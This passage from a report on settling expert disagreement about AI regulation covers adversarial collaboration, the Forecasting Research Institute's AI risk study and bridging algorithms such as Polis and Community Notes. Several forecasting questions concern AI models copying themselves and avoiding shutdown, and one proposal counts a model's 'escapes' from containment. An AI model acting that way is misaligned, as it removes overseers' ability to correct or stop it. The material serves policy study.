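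At the third step, the two sides can drift into a compromise on some peripheral question because a test that suits everyone is hard to find. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* comes from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, which differ so much that few experiments produce a confident prediction from all of them. In the testing example, the two teams might agree to count ordinary software faults because these are easy to count, although the legislature is worried about help with biological weapons. The arbiter can guard against this by asking each side whether an unwelcome result would change its advice to the legislature. If both say no, they need a different test.

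### What past participants report

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked people who had been through the process whether it was worth it. They contacted 87 participants in 18 projects, on subjects from loss aversion to parapsychology, and 29 people from 13 of the projects replied.

Of the 29 respondents, about ten (34%) reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, seven (24%) reported no change, and twelve (41%) gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Nobody thought the results had favoured the opponent's view over their own, and five complained that the opponent hadn't changed their view enough. The respondents found the work harder than an ordinary project, but most rated the result better than their other research and none rated it worse. Serious conflict was rare. Twenty-seven would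 do it again, nine of them only in the right circumstances.

These answers are probably too positive. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a collaboration, so the answers leave out people who had abandoned one. The researchers also relied on what people remembered about their beliefs instead of measuring those beliefs before and after.

Still, the "complicated" answers are encouraging for anyone writing a rule. One participant said the studies had shown when the other side's intuition held and when their own did. If a study found that outside testers catch biological risks, for which developers may lack specialists, but add little on software security, a legislature could require outside testing only for biological risks.

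Three of the respondents had been arbiters, and they described the job mostly as managing people. They paused heated meetings, moved the two sides into separate email threads and chased busy people about deadlines. One analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, so she couldn't favour a side by accident. Respondents also advised choosing opponents for their temperament and including junior researchers, who have less to lose if a theory fails.

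Some of the people with the most at stake will refuse to take part. Isch and colleagues suggest inviting someone on the edge of their circle instead. In a dispute over AI regulation, that person might be an engineer who recently left a company rather than its head of policy.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned

The main attempt to use the method on AI risk took place in April and May 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, left fewer than a million people alive or annual world output below $1 trillion.

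Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were domain experts. All 11 had taken part in an earlier forecasting tournament and had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes that tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, all recommended or approved by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

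Over eight weeks the participants argued on a private forum, wrote forecasts and met in pairs every two weeks. Moderators ran about 35 of these one-hour calls, in which each person summarised the other's view and the pair then looked for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that took people about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour.

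The skeptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion caused little of this slight convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. One skeptic doubled a forecast mainly because most other people's were higher, and another changed a forecast to correct a typo.

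*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) reports the study again in *Risk Analysis*, with a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration". How the organisers chose participants partly explains those limits. They wanted skeptics with estimates below 1% and expected the concerned group to be above 10%, so people in between had little chance of taking part. The skeptics had also kept their low estimates through months of persuasion in the earlier tournament, which made them unusually unlikely to change their minds in two more months. Choosing participants this way is sensible for studying a stubborn disagreement, but the results are weak evidence of how a typical group of experts would respond.

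The preparation was lopsided too. The organisers asked the skeptics to read essays on the case for concern. They also arranged three sessions with AI risk experts, and most of the people who attended were skeptics. They don't mention a matching reading list for the concerned group. An official running something similar should give each side the other's best material.

### Four explanations for the gap

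Rosenberg and colleagues considered four reasons why the groups might disagree.

One hypothesis was that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other or didn't understand each other's arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against this in a survey at the end, in which each side listed the other's best arguments quite accurately. Both sides' lists of skeptical arguments, for example, included the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real-world evidence. But the organisers never asked participants during the project whether they felt understood, which is the part of the second step that makes it a real check. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned case left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity survives only if many things go right. This omission may not mean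 much, because the survey section quotes only one concerned participant making that argument.

The groups expected different things to happen by 2030, but no single development explained much of the gap between their risk estimates. Even when each participant estimated the risk assuming a given event had happened, the two sides usually remained far apart.

The third explanation, that the two groups expected different things in the longer term, had more support. The median skeptic and the median concerned participant both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Three skeptics said it would never happen.

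Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or median human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

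Over a thousand years, the skeptics put the chance of a bad outcome at 30% and the other group put it at 40%. The skeptics' figures for the separate periods add up to almost 40%, because each row is the median of a different set of answers, but the groups look similar either way. Some of the agreement comes from broadening the question, and nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years. The table is most useful as a description of the dispute. Most of the skeptics thought that any disaster would probably come later and was less likely to kill everyone, but they weren't claiming that AI was safe.

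One skeptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity should lead to the same policy response. If many skeptics share this view, a government could get people to support the same rule even if their estimates of the risk differ two-hundredfold. The organisers asked for forecasts, not preferred policies, so the study can't show how many would support such a rule.

The last explanation was a difference in worldview. Skeptics tended to start by observing that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of events rarely unfold as predicted. Concerned participants started from cases where a more intelligent species arrived and others died out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. They also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than skeptics did.

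Another reader of the summary doubted that this last difference was one of worldview, since showing that would require knowing whether the concerned group trusted such arguments on other subjects or only on AI. Someone else pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because there is no precedent. Both objections seem fair, and asking the same people about an unrelated risk would have helped to answer them.

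### Measuring what a crux is worth

People often call something a crux because it sounds important. Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures to check.

Value of information measures how much one person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to a smaller one. Call the main question *U* (an AI catastrophe by 2100) and the possible crux *C*. The measure compares the person's current estimate of *U* with the estimates they would hold if *C* happened and if it didn't, and weights each by how likely they think it is:

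VOI = P(*C*) × D(P(*U*|*C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × D(P(*U*|not *C*), P(*U*))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities *p* and *q*:

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The base-10 logarithms make a change from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than it would on an ordinary scale. This suits a study in which half of the participants gave tiny estimates.

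In one of the study's examples, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens she would raise her estimate to 28%, and if not she would lower it to 15.7%. The distances of these two estimates from her original 20% are 0.0080 and 0.0027, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. A question that told her for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have the maximum value, 0.217. The crux is therefore worth about 2% of a perfect answer, which was about as good as the concerned group's better questions. When Rosenberg and colleagues took each participant's own best question, the median was worth 5% of a perfect answer in the concerned group and 10% among the skeptics.

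Value of discrimination measures how much closer two people expect to be once they know the answer to *C*. It equals their current disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect afterwards, where the disagreement between estimates *a* and *b* is D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*). A positive result means they should converge, and a negative one means they should move further apart.

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar project would conclude that leading models could make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. This result is for a typical pair, a skeptic and a concerned participant, with the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

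| | Now | If testers find these abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yael's estimate of the risk | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake's estimate of the risk | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Disagreement on the log measure | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

Yael thought a positive finding was 31.5% likely, and Blake thought it was 15% likely. The researchers combined these estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.17%. The expected disagreement is then 0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401 = 0.466, which is 0.026, or about 5%, lower than the current disagreement.

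Rosenberg and colleagues report that this would narrow the gap between Blake and Yael from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. They seem to have calculated 21.48 by applying the reduction on the log measure to the gap in points. A simple weighted average of the two possible gaps is 21.7, so resolving the crux would narrow the gap by about one point on average.

The table also shows that the pair would disagree more if testers found the dangerous abilities. They still converge on average because they think testers probably won't find these abilities, in which case Yael would worry less. Blake's estimate would barely change either way. The median skeptic would raise their estimate more than Blake, from 0.1% to 1%, but considered the finding only 1% likely.

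The 5% is low partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later putting it at 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates has to equal their current one. The organisers also asked about one event at a time. Several surprises together might close much more of the gap, but we can't tell from the study how much.

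### What would change whose mind

The medians for a few of the questions show how differently the groups would react to the same news.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of it | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance of it | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can replicate and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
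| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Participants supplied the "if yes" figures, and the researchers calculated the "if no" figures from their other answers.

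Each group would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. If the safety researchers became less worried, the concerned group's estimate would fall sharply and the median skeptic's would not move at all. Learning whether the researchers had changed their minds would therefore be expected to widen the gap, by about 10% for the typical pair. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people expect a colleague whose reasoning they trust to change position only for a good reason, which they distinguish from simple deference. For an official, this means an endorsement from a famous researcher will probably impress only the camp that already respects that researcher.

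The concerned group found a question about economic growth of more than 15% in a year by 2070 more informative than any question about 2030. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight of lower risk and four of neither. Some reasoned that AI must be under control for an economy to grow that fast, and others that AI powerful enough to cause such growth would be dangerous. Collaborators need to agree on how to interpret a result as well as on what to measure, and writing down their predictions would reveal a problem like this before anyone spent money on a test.

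Both groups thought AI was unlikely to solve any of the famous mathematical problems by 2030, but they also estimated that its doing so would hardly change their views on catastrophe. AI could therefore make surprising progress without resolving their disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues warn that the forecasts can't show whether an event would itself raise or lower the risk, so the last row of the table isn't evidence that mandatory testing is useless. The organisers asked people to estimate the risk in a world where the event had happened, and most seem to have considered what else would be true in that world. A government that imposes testing may have done so because something alarming happened, and that danger could cancel out any benefit from the tests. To isolate the effect of a rule, the organisers would have to ask how the risk would change if the rule passed and everything else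 stayed the same.

### How much depends on wording

Even carefully worded questions could be read in different ways. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on the forum LessWrong was confused by the conditions for the METR question. The reader thought that, under one interpretation, one condition was much harder to meet than the others and would take a team of human engineers. One of the skeptics objected to the same question for a different reason, saying that the abilities might exist "only barely" and that discovering them would probably prompt people to improve their safeguards.

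The definition of catastrophe also caused problems. One skeptic raised a forecast after realising that a collapse before 2100 could count even if the last people died later, then lowered it after working out that the economic threshold implied the death of about 85% of the population.

The time people spent on a question could matter more than its content. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% in a world where AI had caused two disasters, the second worse than the first. When the organisers asked again and allowed an hour, the figure was 17%. The skeptics gave a 15% chance that the United States would adopt at least four of 12 proposed AI policies by 2030, but on the longer version they gave a 50% chance of at least five. Different people may have answered each version, and policy news was moving fast that spring, but a regulator still shouldn't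 rely on a ten-minute answer.

The choice of referees was also flawed. Researchers employed by the funder would decide whether AI had "caused" a catastrophe, and a panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether anyone had solved the problem of aligning AI with human goals. The skeptics had little reason to change their minds because of a ruling by the other side's panel. Another question used a better arrangement, in which each camp recommended half the panel's members.

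### Help from a language model

The participants in the 2023 study had no experiment to run, so they could only exchange arguments and wait for 2030. This may be the main reason so few changed their minds. A more recent project, whose question could be tested right away, ended differently.

In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues address a dispute about how people perceive crowds. People who see a display of faces tend to overestimate the share that belongs to a minority. Two camps of researchers disagreed about whether the overestimate is larger when the group is also a minority in the viewer's own community. Barbara Mellers, who led the project, had arbitrated between Kahneman and Hertwig in 2001.

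The team used large language models to extract each camp's claims, identify where they conflicted and draft possible experiments. The researchers then improved the drafts and preregistered two experiments, varying the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. People overestimated more when the minority in the display was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer together in their confidence in the main hypotheses.

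The June 2026 paper by Mellers and colleagues doesn't show that the AI caused the convergence because, as they acknowledge, they did not run a comparison without it. The new data are at least as good an explanation. The project does show that a model can do some of the tedious early work, such as sorting through years of papers to find the claims that actually conflict. That could matter to a regulator, because participants in Isch and colleagues' survey found the early stages especially demanding.

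Mellers and colleagues also suggest that an AI tool can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. That would be harder in a dispute over frontier AI rules, where the company that built the model may have a stake in the outcome. Using models from two competing developers would help a little, but both developers might oppose the same rule. A safer approach is to let the model draft and have both sides choose a human arbiter.

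### Two joint texts by public opponents

Some people on opposing sides of the AI policy debate have published together without running a study. These texts take less time to produce than a full adversarial collaboration and deal more directly with what a law should contain.

In October 2024, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an article for Time, which is also on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, as *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Ball, a policy analyst, had opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed a few weeks earlier. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had supported it. They began by acknowledging this disagreement, then proposed four requirements for frontier developers. Companies would have to disclose major new capabilities when they discovered them, publish the goals and rules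 they train their models to follow, publish their case for believing that a model is safe, and protect employees who report dangers.

Neither Ball nor Kokotajlo gave up his view of the vetoed bill, SB 1047. Ball accepted new duties for developers, and Kokotajlo accepted a package without the bill's provisions for suing developers over catastrophic harm. They could agree because information about what companies are doing is useful to both sides. If Kokotajlo is right about the danger, disclosure gives people a warning, and if Ball is right to distrust early regulation, it gives lawmakers better evidence before they write stricter rules.

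They discussed the proposals at length in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. They later joined an "anti-debate", hosted by Liv Boeree, on whether the government should regulate advanced AI. After a conventional debate, each had to make the best case for the other's position, criticise his own arguments and look for a solution that combined both positions. This is close to the second step of an adversarial collaboration. A legislative committee could use the same format in an afternoon session.

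California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, contains some similar measures, including whistleblower protection, but that doesn't show that lawmakers took them from the article. The influence of the state's own expert group is better documented. Its findings, written up in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani and Singer, 2025), informed the final provisions. SB 1047 had also included whistleblower protection before Ball and Kokotajlo wrote anything together. By 2025 transparency had many other supporters, and Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* lists the two men alongside Yoshua Bengio in a growing coalition. Ball was working at the White House by then, so he may have had more influence through his job than through the article.

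The other text came from two groups with very different forecasts. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI begins to automate AI research and progress accelerates dramatically. The same month, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did. Members of both groups then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what all five authors could accept.

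The *AI 2027* side conceded that AI would behave like a normal technology until much stronger systems arrived, which might not happen before the end of the decade. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that if such systems did arrive soon, the effects would not be normal. All five participants expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, so safety could not depend on training alone.

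Kapoor and his co-authors jointly recommended keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own, requiring developers to be transparent, introducing independent audits, and building governments' capacity to follow what the industry is doing. They also wanted governments to watch for a company secretly using AI to rapidly improve its own AI. They still thought it was generally good for AI to spread through the economy.

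SB 53 was already law when the article appeared in November 2025, so the article can't have been a source for it. Later laws may well include some of the same measures, but audits and transparency were such common proposals by then that a match would be weak evidence of influence.

Both texts mainly record what their authors agree on, so they are closer to the work of a small consensus panel than to a map of disagreement. An official who wants to know where the authors disagree has to look elsewhere. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists six claims by Kapoor and Narayanan that the *AI 2027* side rejects. Two of them bear on regulation. One is that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems even if nobody knows how to align them, and the other is that governments should give low priority to risks they consider speculative. Kapoor and Narayanan explain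 in a guide to AI as Normal Technology why a middle ground is hard to find, and observe that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

The dispute over control would suit an adversarial collaboration. One team could try to make a model cause harm while another tried to contain it using only outside restrictions. Both sides would agree beforehand on how many escapes would count as failure. How much priority to give speculative risks is largely a question of values, and no experiment will settle it. A legislature could instead ask both sides how much they would spend on a risk that nobody can yet measure, and then decide for itself.

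## Ranking statements by agreement across opposing groups

A policy Delphi or an adversarial collaboration stays small because somebody has to read and answer what the participants write. Bridging-based ranking can include thousands of people, since most of them only click to agree or disagree with short statements. The organiser collects many more votes but far fewer of the reasons behind them. The votes can show where opposing groups agree or where they disagree most, depending on how the organiser ranks the statements.

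### How Polis finds groups

Polis is an open-source web application for large online consultations. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain how it works. An organiser posts a question and usually a few starting statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements for others to vote on.

1. The software builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Where somebody never voted on a statement, the software fills in the average vote on it. It drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.
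2. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together.
3. It divides the map into between two and five groups, choosing the number that gives the most compact and best separated ones.
4. It estimates the share of each group that agrees with each statement.
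5. It multiplies these shares to get a score for the statement, which Small and colleagues call group-aware consensus.

For group *g* and statement *c*, the estimate in the fourth step is:

*P*(*g*, *c*) = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 start every statement at one half and stop a single vote from producing a score of 0% or 100%. With groups numbered 1 to *k*, the final score is:

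Consensus(*c*) = *P*(1, *c*) × *P*(2, *c*) × … × *P*(*k*, *c*)

If almost everyone in one group rejects a statement, the product is close to zero, however large the other groups are. Small and colleagues chose the formula to guard against a tyranny of the majority.

Polis also calculates which statements set each group apart. It divides the share of a group that voted a certain way on a statement by the share of everyone else who did, then multiplies the result by a measure of statistical confidence. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) describes Polis as producing both the statements that best distinguish the groups and the points of consensus between them. An organiser who publishes only the points of consensus is therefore choosing to omit the statements that distinguish the groups.

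### One set of votes, two lists

Suppose 1,000 people vote on statements about AI rules, and the software sorts the voters into a group of 900 and a group of 100. Everyone votes on statement X, which would require a licence to train the largest models, and statement Y, which would require developers to report serious incidents to a regulator.

| | X (licences) | Y (incident reports) |
|---|---|---|
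| Support in the group of 900 | 90% | 60% |
| Support in the group of 100 | 20% | 60% |
| Overall support | 83% | 60% |
| Product of the group shares | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Gap between the groups | 70 points | 0 points |

X wins an ordinary vote, with 830 supporters (810 + 20) to Y's 600 (540 + 60). Y wins when the two groups' levels of support are multiplied together. Polis uses this product, with a small correction for low vote counts. X also comes first if the organiser sorts statements by divisiveness, the gap in support between the groups.

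A minister who saw only the top of the bridging list would learn that incident reporting has moderate support everywhere, but not that the two groups disagree about licensing or that most people want it. If she acted on the list alone, she would choose a measure with 230 fewer supporters. That may be the right choice if the group of 100 would bear most of the cost of licensing, but she can't judge this without seeing X.

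Like Schneider's polarisation index for a policy Delphi, the gap does not measure splits inside a group. A third statement that half of each group supports would rank last for divisiveness, although its product of 0.25 is higher than X's. To find such a statement, the organiser also needs to list the overall split.

### How Community Notes scores a correction

Community Notes, the feature that X uses to add corrections to posts, works without dividing people into groups. Contributors write notes and rate each other's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the feature's original name, describe the model that decides which notes the public sees. It predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n*:

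predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The first term, *μ*, is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The note's term, *i*ₙ, is its helpfulness after the model accounts for everything else. The last term, for viewpoint, is the product of the rater's and the note's positions on a single line, which the software works out from past ratings. It is positive when the two are on the same side.

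Suppose two equally lenient raters have viewpoints of +1 and −1, and *μ* is 0.5. If both call a note helpful, the model can fit their ratings with a note term of 0.5 and a note viewpoint of zero. If only the first rater does, the model can fit the ratings with a note term of zero and a note viewpoint of 0.5, which predicts 1 for the first rater and 0 for the second. X publishes notes according to the note term, so the note in the second case stays hidden.

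A harder case is a note that only one side has rated. Ten people at +1 call it helpful, and nobody at −1 has seen it. Both explanations now fit equally well. Wojcik and colleagues settle this by making the note term more expensive. The software looks for the values that minimise the prediction errors plus a penalty:

0.15 × (*i*ᵤ² + *i*ₙ² + *μ*²) + 0.03 × (*f*ᵤ² + *f*ₙ²)

The penalty on the note term is five times the penalty on the viewpoint term, so in this example the total penalty is smallest when about 0.42 of the missing 0.5 goes to the viewpoint term and only 0.08 to the note term. People on one side can't raise a note above the threshold, however many of them vote for it, unless people on the other side vote for it too.

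In the 2022 version, X showed a note if the note's own term reached 0.40, marked it as not helpful at −0.08 or below, and asked for more ratings in between. X has since added to the system, and a high note term alone is no longer enough for a note to be shown. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists several additions, including separate models for topics and for groups of users, a minimum surplus of helpful ratings, and a rule that the note's viewpoint must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

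### Does it pick better notes?

Before the change, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be helpful. Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked for Twitter (as X was then called), compared the two rules in a survey of 7,387 users in December 2021. Compared with people who saw no note, those who saw notes chosen by the old rule were 22% less likely to agree with the misleading post, and those who saw notes chosen by the new type of model were 41% less likely. Republicans rated the new selection about ten percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats rated it about three points more helpful.

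The 41% figure is probably too high, because the researchers used the same survey to choose between algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison is usually partly due to luck. In a new survey of 15,935 users the following April, the effect was 26%. That survey did not include a comparison with the old rule, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

X switched to the new rule on 28 February 2022 and told contributors about it in a banner. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch. Contributors split less cleanly into two opposing camps afterward, and a score for this division fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39% of the total. Fewer notes received a verdict either way. Independent evaluators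 gave the later notes a higher average score, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The study can't show that the algorithm caused any of this, because the number of contributors was growing at the same time. If the algorithm was the cause, people may start to rate and write differently once they know that statements with cross-party agreement are ranked higher. That is useful on a social network, but in a consultation it could make the public look more united than it is. A regulator who wants a map of disagreement should therefore tell participants at the start that it will publish the divisive statements too.

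Peng and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Rescuing Counterspeech*, give a good reason to use bridging for corrections. Suppose group A tends to believe a false claim and group B doesn't. A reply that only A likes probably repeats the error, and a reply that only B likes won't persuade the people who believe it. A correction therefore has to appeal to both groups. This argument depends on there being a false claim to correct, so it doesn't carry over to a choice between policies, where a proposal that one group hates may still be the best one, or at least one the legislature ought to consider.

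### Taiwan

Small and colleagues write that Polis has influenced government decisions most in Taiwan. Volunteers from the country's civic technology community built a consultation platform called vTaiwan at a minister's request, and used Polis on it to discuss issues including Uber, Airbnb, online alcohol sales and the sharing of sexual images without consent.

The Uber consultation of 2015 is the best-known example. The votes separated people who wanted to keep the service from people who sided with the taxi drivers, and the participants then looked for statements that both groups could support. Officials took these statements into a public meeting with the company and the taxi trade. In 2016 the government created a legal category for taxis that customers book through an app, with licensed drivers. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) credits Polis with informing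 this policy but criticizes Polis's scoring. The meeting probably mattered as much as the ranking, because the parties had to say there what they would accept.

Taiwan has also consulted the public about AI. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to a random sample of residents, and about 450 people met online in small groups to discuss false information, including scam advertisements that use AI to imitate celebrities. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud act that requires platforms to check who their advertisers are and to remove fraudulent advertisements. Audrey Tang, who organised the consultation as digital minister, has presented the law as a result of it, but officials were already under pressure to act on scams.

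The 2024 consultation relied more on small-group discussion than on ranking statements. It dealt with how criminals use AI and how platforms sell advertising, so the act isn't a frontier AI rule. Still, the consultation suggests that ordinary people can help with an AI question when the harm is familiar. Most participants had probably seen an ad with a fake celebrity selling shares, but very few would have an opinion about how to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

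### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how the company and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked the public that year what a constitution should include. They used Polis to ask about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own.

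The roughly 1,000 participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Polis found two groups of participants, which agreed on most statements. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those with enough support in both groups, and reworded them as instructions to a model. According to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023), this produced 75 principles, which Anthropic compared with an existing set of 58.

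Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The first showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did equally well in language and mathematics. The public consultation had an unusually direct result, since people's votes changed how a model behaved.

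The organisers left out statements that divided the groups. One participant, for example, wanted the AI to put the common good ahead of individual rights, while another wanted it to put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. A chatbot still has to respond when a user asks whether the government should be able to force people to be vaccinated. Without a principle on the subject, its answer depends on the rest of its training, which the developer chooses.

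Dropping the divisive statements was reasonable for an experiment in training a model, because a model can't easily follow contradictory instructions. It would be a mistake in a consultation about a law, because it would discard what the votes showed about where the public was divided.

### Writing a policy in two weeks

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) went further in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* and produced finished policies. They developed their process under an OpenAI programme that funded experiments in public input. The process runs on Remesh, a platform where participants answer questions in their own words and then vote on each other's answers.

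1. Between 200 and 300 people, chosen to represent the American public, read about an issue, discuss it and propose what an AI assistant should do.
2. Software ranks their answers by agreement across demographic groups. A language model, GPT-4, turns the best ones into 30 to 40 draft clauses, and the organisers select 7 to 15.
3. Experts revise the draft.
4. A second group of the public comments on it and supplies reasons for and against.
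5. About 1,000 people vote on the final version.

The score in the second step is the lowest level of agreement in any group:

*b* = min(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ)

Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the shares of groups 1 to *n* that agree. In the example with licences and incident reports, X would score 0.2 and Y would score 0.6. Participants can vote on only a small fraction of the answers, so Remesh predicts the rest of their votes.

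Konya and colleagues ran the process three times. Each run took about two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost around $10,000. The final policy on medical advice had 75% support, the one on vaccine information 78%, and the one on wars and conflicts 81%. Support was at least 70% in every demographic group they checked, and at least 72% among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

These figures are impressive for vaccines, on which American politics is bitterly divided. But participants voted on only one policy, so the result doesn't show that they preferred it to any alternative. Support also rose after they went through the clauses one by one, perhaps because they understood the policy better or because they had got used to agreeing with it. The organisers found the experts through their own contacts and chose the clauses for the first draft themselves. Konya and colleagues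 acknowledge that biased or ignorant organisers could do a lot of damage at both steps.

They also acknowledge that the process doesn't handle questions that somebody has to decide without a consensus. They suggest replacing the bridging score with a simple count of approvals then. That would produce a decision, but a rule-maker would still need to know who had lost the vote and why. The reasons for and against that people supply in the fourth step are more helpful for this. The organisers choose the most popular reasons on each side and show them to the final voters, so this is the only part of the process that deliberately records disagreement.

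Later consultations have reached more people but have not come much closer to producing a binding rule. Before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, its organisers consulted more than 10,000 people through Make.org, a French platform where people propose answers and vote on them. In its Global Dialogues series, the Collective Intelligence Project has surveyed about 1,000 people worldwide at a time on AI. Both covered AI broadly, but a government drafting duties for frontier developers would have to ask narrower questions.

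### Bland statements win

Critics of bridging often complain that it favours statements nobody could object to, and the arithmetic supports them. If 98% of one group and 97% of the other agree that "AI should be safe", the product is 0.95. No proposal with real trade-offs can score that high, even though the statement gives a regulator nothing to act on.

Blair and colleagues used three bridging formulas to rank 54 comments that 339 people had voted on in a Polis consultation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage. Each formula put a different comment first. One was that something had to be done about inequality and that the policy was a "good if imperfect start", another that customers would have to pay more, and the third that no business should pay less than a livable wage. The third is a fairly definite position, so bridging doesn't always select vague statements, but the choice of formula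 can determine whether it does.

The policies from Konya and colleagues suggest that the question people are asked matters too. One clause required AI assistants to trust medical journals over pharmaceutical companies when the two conflict, which is specific enough to follow and which some people would dislike. The organisers had asked what an assistant should do in particular situations, and that kind of question is harder to answer with a slogan. A regulator could go further and accept only statements that specify who has to do what.

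### Minorities can disappear

Multiplying the group shares protects a minority only if the software places it in a group of its own. Polis sorts voters into two to five groups on a two-dimensional map. Thirty independent safety researchers among 1,000 voters would probably be placed in a larger group, where their votes would hardly affect that group's share.

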